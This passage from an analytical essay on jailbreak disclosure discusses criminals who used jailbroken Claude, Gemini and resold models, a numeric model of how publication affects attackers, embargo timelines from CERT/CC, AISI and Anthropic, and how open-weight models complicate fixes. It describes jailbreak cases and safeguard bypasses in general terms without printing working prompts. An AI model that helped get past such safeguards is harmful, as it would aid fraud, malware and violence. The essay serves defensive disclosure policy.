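Former members told Juelich that AI had helped them build more powerful explosives and coordinate smaller units. She didn't measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities or test whether the same jailbreak tactics would work against the latest safeguards. Some of the group's questions were general ones that a model might have answered without a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, but HSToday notes that the group's use of AI was still limited to conventional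 attacks.

Two cases from 2026 fit Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other example, Russian cybercriminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum in March explaining how to bypass Claude Opus's safeguards. By June, Trim was selling a hacking tool built on those methods to the same audience. Criminals evidently publish jailbreaks for each other regardless of what researchers do. Trim also seems to have expected that people who could read the tutorial for free would pay for something more convenient.

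Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes the other case, a lone fraudster who targeted supporters of Donald Trump and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The fraudster had worked mostly by hand since 2021, then used a jailbroken Gemini model to spread malware, run financial scams and impersonate an American veteran. The fraudster could already do most of this, so the jailbreak probably increased speed and scale more than it added new abilities.

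Some offenders never need to learn a jailbreak because they can buy access to a service that uses one. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. If the developer of the underlying model blocks the jailbreak such a service uses, all the service's customers lose access until the seller finds another. Publishing the jailbreak might lead the developer to block it, because the developer would probably see it, but a private report would do the same without giving the method to anyone else.

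Others say they find their own jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a Russian-speaking criminal who claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions on security topics within a day of its release. The claim may be a boast, and even if it was true, the jailbreak may have provided only the sort of help that weaker models gave without one.

Developers can best judge how much published jailbreaks help attackers, since they can examine the conversations on accounts they ban. OpenAI (2025) described banning accounts that Russian-speaking criminals had apparently used to develop malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors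 run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In each case, the developer could try to find out whether the offender had copied a public jailbreak, devised one, bought access to one or needed none. Totals for each group would show how often publication mattered without revealing any method.

If prices for jailbroken services regularly fell after researchers published a new method, that would suggest publication was making jailbreaks easier to get. Hughes and colleagues propose a related use of prices, which is to track what sellers charge for sexualised fake images made with jailbroken or poorly guarded AI as a sign of how well some safeguards work.

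### The same assumption on both sides

Until such data exist, both the likely harm of publication and the benefit of a private fix have to be estimated from how hard jailbreaks are to find. If attackers can easily find another jailbreak, fixing one prevents little misuse and publishing one adds little. If jailbreaks take a long time to find, a fix can force attackers to search for many more hours, and publication can save them at least as many.

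Suppose 1,000 attackers will each spend up to eight hours looking for a jailbreak. All of a model's jailbreaks are equally easy to find, and anyone can copy a published one immediately. An easy model has 1,000 jailbreaks, and finding one takes ten minutes on average. A hard model has four, and finding one takes 40 hours on average. If the average search takes *T* hours and the chance of success is the same in every hour, an attacker succeeds within eight hours with probability 1 − e^(−8/*T*).

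| | Easy model | Hard model |
|---|---|---|
| Average search at the start | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| Average search after the developer blocks one jailbreak | 10.01 minutes | 53 hours |
| Attackers who succeed at the start | 1,000 | 181 |
| Attackers who succeed after a private fix | 1,000 | 139 |
| Attackers who succeed if someone publishes a jailbreak before the fix | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the easy model, neither fixing the jailbreak nor publishing it changes how many attackers succeed. On the hard model, the fix stops 42 attackers, but publishing the jailbreak before the fix lets another 819 succeed. If the finder publishes only after the developer has completely blocked the jailbreak, the number of successful attackers stays at 139. Most of the benefit of coordinated disclosure in this example therefore comes from fixing the jailbreak before publishing it.

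Calling a jailbreak too dangerous to publish is inconsistent with saying it isn't worth fixing because attackers will just find another. If attackers can easily find another, they don't need the published one. Michael Bargury's case for publishing prompt injections immediately avoids this inconsistency because he assumes that a replacement can often be found the same day. But his conclusion doesn't apply to a model that takes specialists 40 hours to break.

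The case for secrecy also depends on the model. Keeping one more jailbreak secret would protect very little on the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply. But publishing a universal jailbreak that still worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could save each attacker $14,000 or more, by FAR.AI's estimate, and the developer would have good reason to fix it quickly.

### Where the benefit and the harm differ

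Publishing a jailbreak that is very hard to find but easy to copy does far more harm than a private fix would prevent. Suppose a model has only one jailbreak, which takes 4,000 hours to find on average. Two of the 1,000 attackers would find it within eight hours. A private fix stops those two, while publication before the fix lets the other 998 use it too. Rescorla's point about rediscovery applies here. The private fix is still valuable because the finder's notes might leak.

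The harm is smaller if a jailbreak takes skill to use. If only one in ten of the attackers who hadn't found a jailbreak could make the published one work, publication would add about 82 successful attackers on the hard model in the table, instead of 819. Those attackers would add to the harm only if they also wanted something that only this model could provide.

The balance is different for open-weight models, because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Since jailbreaks for hosted models soon stop working, some forum users have shared well-established ones for downloaded models, which Hughes and colleagues describe as "frozen in time". These jailbreaks are more reliable, but the models are slower, generally much weaker, and need a lot of computing power.

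A published jailbreak also helps attackers more against some open-weight models than others. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, known techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from the three smallest models by about 21 percentage points on average. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before, possibly because they misunderstood the rewritten requests or had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Old techniques may therefore be useless against some open-weight models, but if a new one worked on a capable and otherwise well-guarded model, attackers could keep using it for as long as they had a copy of the model.

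## Can an embargo work across rival developers and downloadable models?

When a model is hard to jailbreak, it matters a great deal whether its developer blocks a technique before or after the public learns about it. Coordinated disclosure uses an embargo to let the developer block it first. In software, the embargo usually ends when the vendor has a patch, but a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. It may also work on several competing companies' products or on models people have already downloaded.

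### What the time is for

The developer mainly needs the embargo to train a partial defence. A finder who waits for a complete fix before publishing may never publish. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique Amazon reported, but Fable 5 was offline for most of that time, so a developer under less pressure might take longer.

Other developers need time too, because they have to check whether the technique works on their own models before they can train a defence. They can't start until somebody tells them about it.

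Customers and officials can use an embargo to prepare, though they have less to do than for a software flaw. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a plan that OpenAI drew up after a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The plan gives affected organisations a head start to adapt the patch or filter out attacks, and then the responders bring in governments. A customer of a hosted model has no patch to adapt, but a business that runs a chatbot could restrict what the chatbot can do, and officials could decide whether a dangerous model should stay available.

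### When it should end

Under OpenAI's plan, responders would reconsider the date if attackers started using the flaw, details leaked, a public patch revealed the flaw, or slow repairs were putting users at greater risk. All of these reasons except the revealing patch also apply to jailbreaks of hosted models.

An embargo also needs a final date. Developers decide for themselves when a partial defence is good enough, so without a deadline they could keep a finder quiet indefinitely. Anthropic accepts this reasoning when it is the finder. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how it reports flaws in other people's software. If the maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator, and it still publishes when the disclosure deadline passes. Researchers in Anthropic's weapons bounty, however, have no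 such date and need the company's consent to publish.

For a jailbreak, the two sides could agree at the start on a success rate, such as one attempt in a hundred, and end the embargo when the technique falls below that rate or the final date arrives. The finder could still keep the prompt private after that.

### How long embargoes last

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days under the policy it adopted in 2021. Anthropic has also used 90 days, but will set much shorter periods for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It links the change to AI tools that find flaws faster and more cheaply.

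Published jailbreak research contains fewer examples. One is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), in which AISI described its automated method for finding universal jailbreaks.

| Policy or case | What it covers | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's general policy | Software flaws | 45 days, with or without a patch |
| Project Zero's 2021 policy | Software flaws | 90 days, or 30 days after the patch if the vendor met the deadline |
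| Anthropic until the end of 2026 | Software flaws it finds | 90 days |
| Anthropic from January 2027 | Software flaws it finds | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch is out if that is sooner |
| CERT/CC's jailbreak notice (2025) | Two jailbreaks of several companies' products | 50 days for most companies, 38 for Meta and 17 for X |
| AISI's Boundary Point paper (2026) | An attack on two companies' safeguards | At least 42 days |
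| Transluce's policy (2026) | Severe flaws, including universal jailbreaks | Up to 60 days, or longer by agreement |

The software policies make exceptions for emergencies. From January, Anthropic will aim to publish within seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. In ordinary cases, it may give maintainers 14 more days if they are making progress. It will also generally withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it.

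A hosted model's customers don't need those 30 days because the developer installs the defence for them. An embargo on a jailbreak that affects only one hosted model could therefore be shorter than one on a software flaw, if training the defence takes no longer than writing a patch. The jailbreak periods in the table are similar to the software ones, but nobody seems to have based them on measurements of how long developers need.

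### What AISI published and what it held back

AISI had to choose a publication date knowing that a complete fix was unlikely. Davies and colleagues write that their attack exploits basic properties of classifiers and that developers can't simply patch it. They told Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards they had tested, about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced it with AISI's help and started work on defences.

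Davies and colleagues explain the general idea in their paper but leave out the code, the attack strings and important details of the algorithm. To check that these omissions would make a difference, they watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. UK AISI adds in its post about the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help.

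Davies and colleagues argue that publication does more good than harm because many other organisations rely on classifiers and should know about the weakness. Those organisations also need to know to look for suspicious patterns across many requests rather than judge each one separately. The researchers add that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already.

The argument about other defenders is persuasive because the attack could work against classifiers that AISI never tested. But AISI mentions giving advance notice only to the two companies it tested, so other developers apparently learned about the attack at the same time as attackers. Withholding details gave those developers some extra time, but that protection may not last because better AI tools could help attackers fill in the gaps. The claim about sophisticated attackers is a guess, and if it is right, withholding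 the details mainly stops less capable people.

### Telling every affected developer

AISI knew whom to tell because it had attacked two particular systems. When a technique also works on other models, the finder has to discover which ones are vulnerable, and the obvious way is to try it on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that safe-harbour promises may not cover jailbreaks. A finder who warns eight companies may therefore be admitting to each of them to having broken its rules.

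CERT/CC's 2025 notice about two jailbreaks shows that even an experienced coordinator can struggle to treat every company equally. X had 17 days to respond, while most of the other companies had 50. CERT/CC doesn't explain why, although a coordinator might learn late that a product is affected. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't record when, or whether, CERT/CC told Microsoft. CERT/CC described both techniques in general terms and didn't print a working prompt, which limited the harm to any company that wasn't ready.

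Confidentiality terms are another obstacle, because the NDAs in the weapons bounties don't clearly allow a finder to tell a second developer. A finder may therefore have to choose between the reward and warning other developers. The finder might avoid this conflict by warning the others before applying to a bounty, but that could disqualify the submission.

Every recipient adds some risk of a leak. Suppose each company has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the technique each week, independently of the others. Over seven weeks, one company would have about a 7 per cent chance of leaking it. With eight companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁶, or about 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a finder might hesitate to tell everyone at once. The finder could instead start with the companies that need the most time, so that all of them finish at about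 the same date and those told later hold the technique for less time.

According to Zorz, OpenAI plans to choose who receives early information about software flaws based on how much they protect others, how much time they need and whether they can handle sensitive information. Each recipient would get only the information its job requires. With a jailbreak, a developer needs the working prompt to train a defence, while a government office may only need to know which products are affected and what the jailbreak makes them help with.

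The plan leaves the final decision about early access to the maintainers of the flawed software. When a jailbreak works on eight companies' models, there is no single maintainer to decide, and each company has commercial reasons to want its rivals told late or the public told early. An outside coordinator would be better placed to make the decision.

If a coordinator delays publication until every developer has a defence, the slowest developer sets the date for everyone. Publishing sooner lets attackers use the technique on a model that has no defence yet. A longer embargo would do little to protect that model if attackers can already break it easily in other ways. If it is otherwise hard to break, the case for allowing more time, or for publishing without the prompt, is stronger.

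### Sharing among the largest companies

Some developers already have a private way to warn each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives jailbreaks as an example of what they might share. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

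There is some evidence that companies use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, the time they took to reach other members or any example of a defence that resulted. Longpre and colleagues, who built the reporting tool FLARE-AI, had found little evidence that developers passed outside reports on to competitors. Both accounts could be right, because the sharing is confidential and companies may mostly share jailbreaks that their own staff find.

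The agreement's main gap is that it leaves out some developers. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. CERT/CC listed eight products as affected by the first of its two jailbreaks, and three of them came from companies outside the Forum: DeepSeek, Mistral and X. A warning shared only among members would not have reached those companies.

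The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside the group, starting with other leading developers. The companies that most need a warning may be the hardest to include, because members may be less willing to trust new recipients with working attacks. Outside researchers can't use the agreement directly, so they depend on a member to pass their reports on.

### Pliny's withheld technique

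Some finders set their own embargoes. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, often posts successful attacks on X. On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced a technique that was supposedly universal and nearly impossible to patch, but said it would stay private for a disclosure period.

By early December, more than four months later, neither Pliny nor any developer appears to have published the technique, confirmed that it worked or announced a defence. Developers may have blocked it quietly or asked for more time, or the technique may have been less powerful than Pliny claimed.

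If the technique was nearly unpatchable, waiting for a patch made little sense. Developers could still have used the delay to watch for accounts using the technique, and Pliny could have used that time to warn every company affected, but outsiders can't tell whether either happened. The announcement also carried a small risk, because other skilled people could learn from it that such a technique might exist and was worth looking for.

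A finder could make this kind of embargo easier to check, without revealing the method, by publishing the date each company received the report and the date the embargo ends. The finder could also post a hash of the prompt, which wouldn't reveal the wording but would later prove that the finder had that exact prompt on the day the hash was posted.

### Models that anyone can download

An embargo on a jailbreak for an open-weight model can't end with a fix for everyone, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

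The developer of a downloadable model also cannot warn everyone who needs to know, because any company can run a copy for its own customers and the developer may not know which companies do. Companies that were warned could put a classifier in front of their copies, but so many would have to be told that the warning would barely be private.

The problem extends to hosted models when the same technique also works on open-weight ones. After six weeks, the hosted model's developer may have blocked the technique, but publishing it would still expose the open-weight copies. CERT/CC's notice lists services from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, all of which have also released open-weight models. Any changes those companies made to their services wouldn't alter the copies on other people's computers.

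The finder therefore has to decide whether publication would ever be acceptable, and more time won't make that easier. The decision depends mostly on whether the jailbreak gives attackers something they lack. Often it doesn't, because anyone who controls a model's parameters can alter the model to stop it refusing. Some companies also sell access to models without the usual restrictions, and an attacker who can get the same help there doesn't need a jailbreak. Wright (2026) reports on one such service in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*.

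A short embargo can still be useful for an open-weight model. Within weeks, the developer can use the report to train its next release, and hosting companies that hear about it can add their own filters. If the model is so capable that publication would be dangerous without a fix, the finder should withhold the working prompt permanently rather than set a publication date unrelated to the danger.

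### Are flaws found with AI already public?

Even if nobody leaks a flaw, an embargo protects people only until someone else finds it. In April 2026, software maintainers began to argue that AI had made such rediscovery likely. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a system for running data centres. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, he described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models (Stanley, 2026). He was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw these researchers reported, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

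Bachmeyer (2026) replied that maintainers should treat these flaws as publicly known, since a model that finds a bug for a defender can find it for an attacker. Tarreau (2026), who helps maintain the Linux kernel, had already largely given up on embargoes. He published fixes promptly and left unnecessary details out of the notes. He thought every day of waiting left users exposed to anyone who happened to find the same problem. He added that a determined attacker didn't need the strongest model and could run a small one several times instead.

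Others thought the cost of finding a flaw mattered. Dahlman (2026) distinguished between a flaw that someone finds with a small model on a home computer and one that takes Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. He also warned that dropping embargoes wouldn't speed up fixes, because it would interrupt maintainers more often.

Stanley summed up the practical arguments the next day. His team was handling so many private reports that it was breaking embargoes by accident, and open discussion would let more people help. On the other hand, colleagues had told him that searching with public AI services was slow and expensive. He decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

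The Linux kernel's developers went further in May. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public, as quoted in Peisach (2026), *Documentation*. Tarreau wrote the new guidance and gave as its reason that such findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers", according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Torvalds also complained that the private list wasted everyone's time because people reporting bugs couldn't see what others had already submitted, according to Tom's Hardware. Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the kernel developers and the maintainers of three widely used internet address servers also seemed to agree with Stanley.

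The Linux kernel documentation reserves the private security list for urgent bugs that attackers can easily exploit. VPNCentral's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made Linux security list hard* explains that people who report bugs shouldn't publish a working demonstration if it could cause harm, but should mention that they have one and send it privately if the maintainers ask.

People also disagree about how often AI users find the same bugs. ROI AI (2026), who had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports, wrote that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. ROI AI was unhappy that OpenStack had made one serious bug public, and would not have reported it if it had known OpenStack would do this. The PHP flaws are a better-documented case of overlap. The security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. The responders still spent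 two months preparing before the public announcement.

### Why the argument fits jailbreaks less well

Tarreau mainly objects that embargoes delay fixes. In open-source software, fixes are public, so maintainers who want to keep a flaw secret have to hold back the fix too. A company that hosts its model can deploy a defence without announcing it, so an embargo need not leave its users exposed.

Open discussion also does less to help fix a jailbreak than a Linux kernel bug, because anyone can suggest a kernel patch, but only Anthropic can retrain the classifiers that protect Claude.

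The point about rediscovery applies better, though how well depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find. AISI's automated attack took months to develop, although each run against the two companies' classifiers then cost only a few hundred dollars. Knowing that software did the searching doesn't help much in estimating how many other people could do the same. Dahlman's question about cost is more useful, as long as the answer includes the cost of building the tool.

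Suppose other people have a 5 per cent chance each week of finding a particular technique. After six weeks, the chance that somebody has found it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 50 per cent, the six-week chance rises to about 98 per cent. This risk gives the developer good reason to work faster and is a reason to shorten the time allowed for a fix. It is a much weaker reason to publish before the fix is ready, because publishing would give the technique to every attacker who hadn't found it.

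If developers applied the kernel's rule about demonstrations to jailbreaks, the prompt would count as the working demonstration. The finder would follow a familiar approach, announcing that a jailbreak exists, describing it in general terms and sending the prompt only to the companies that can block it.
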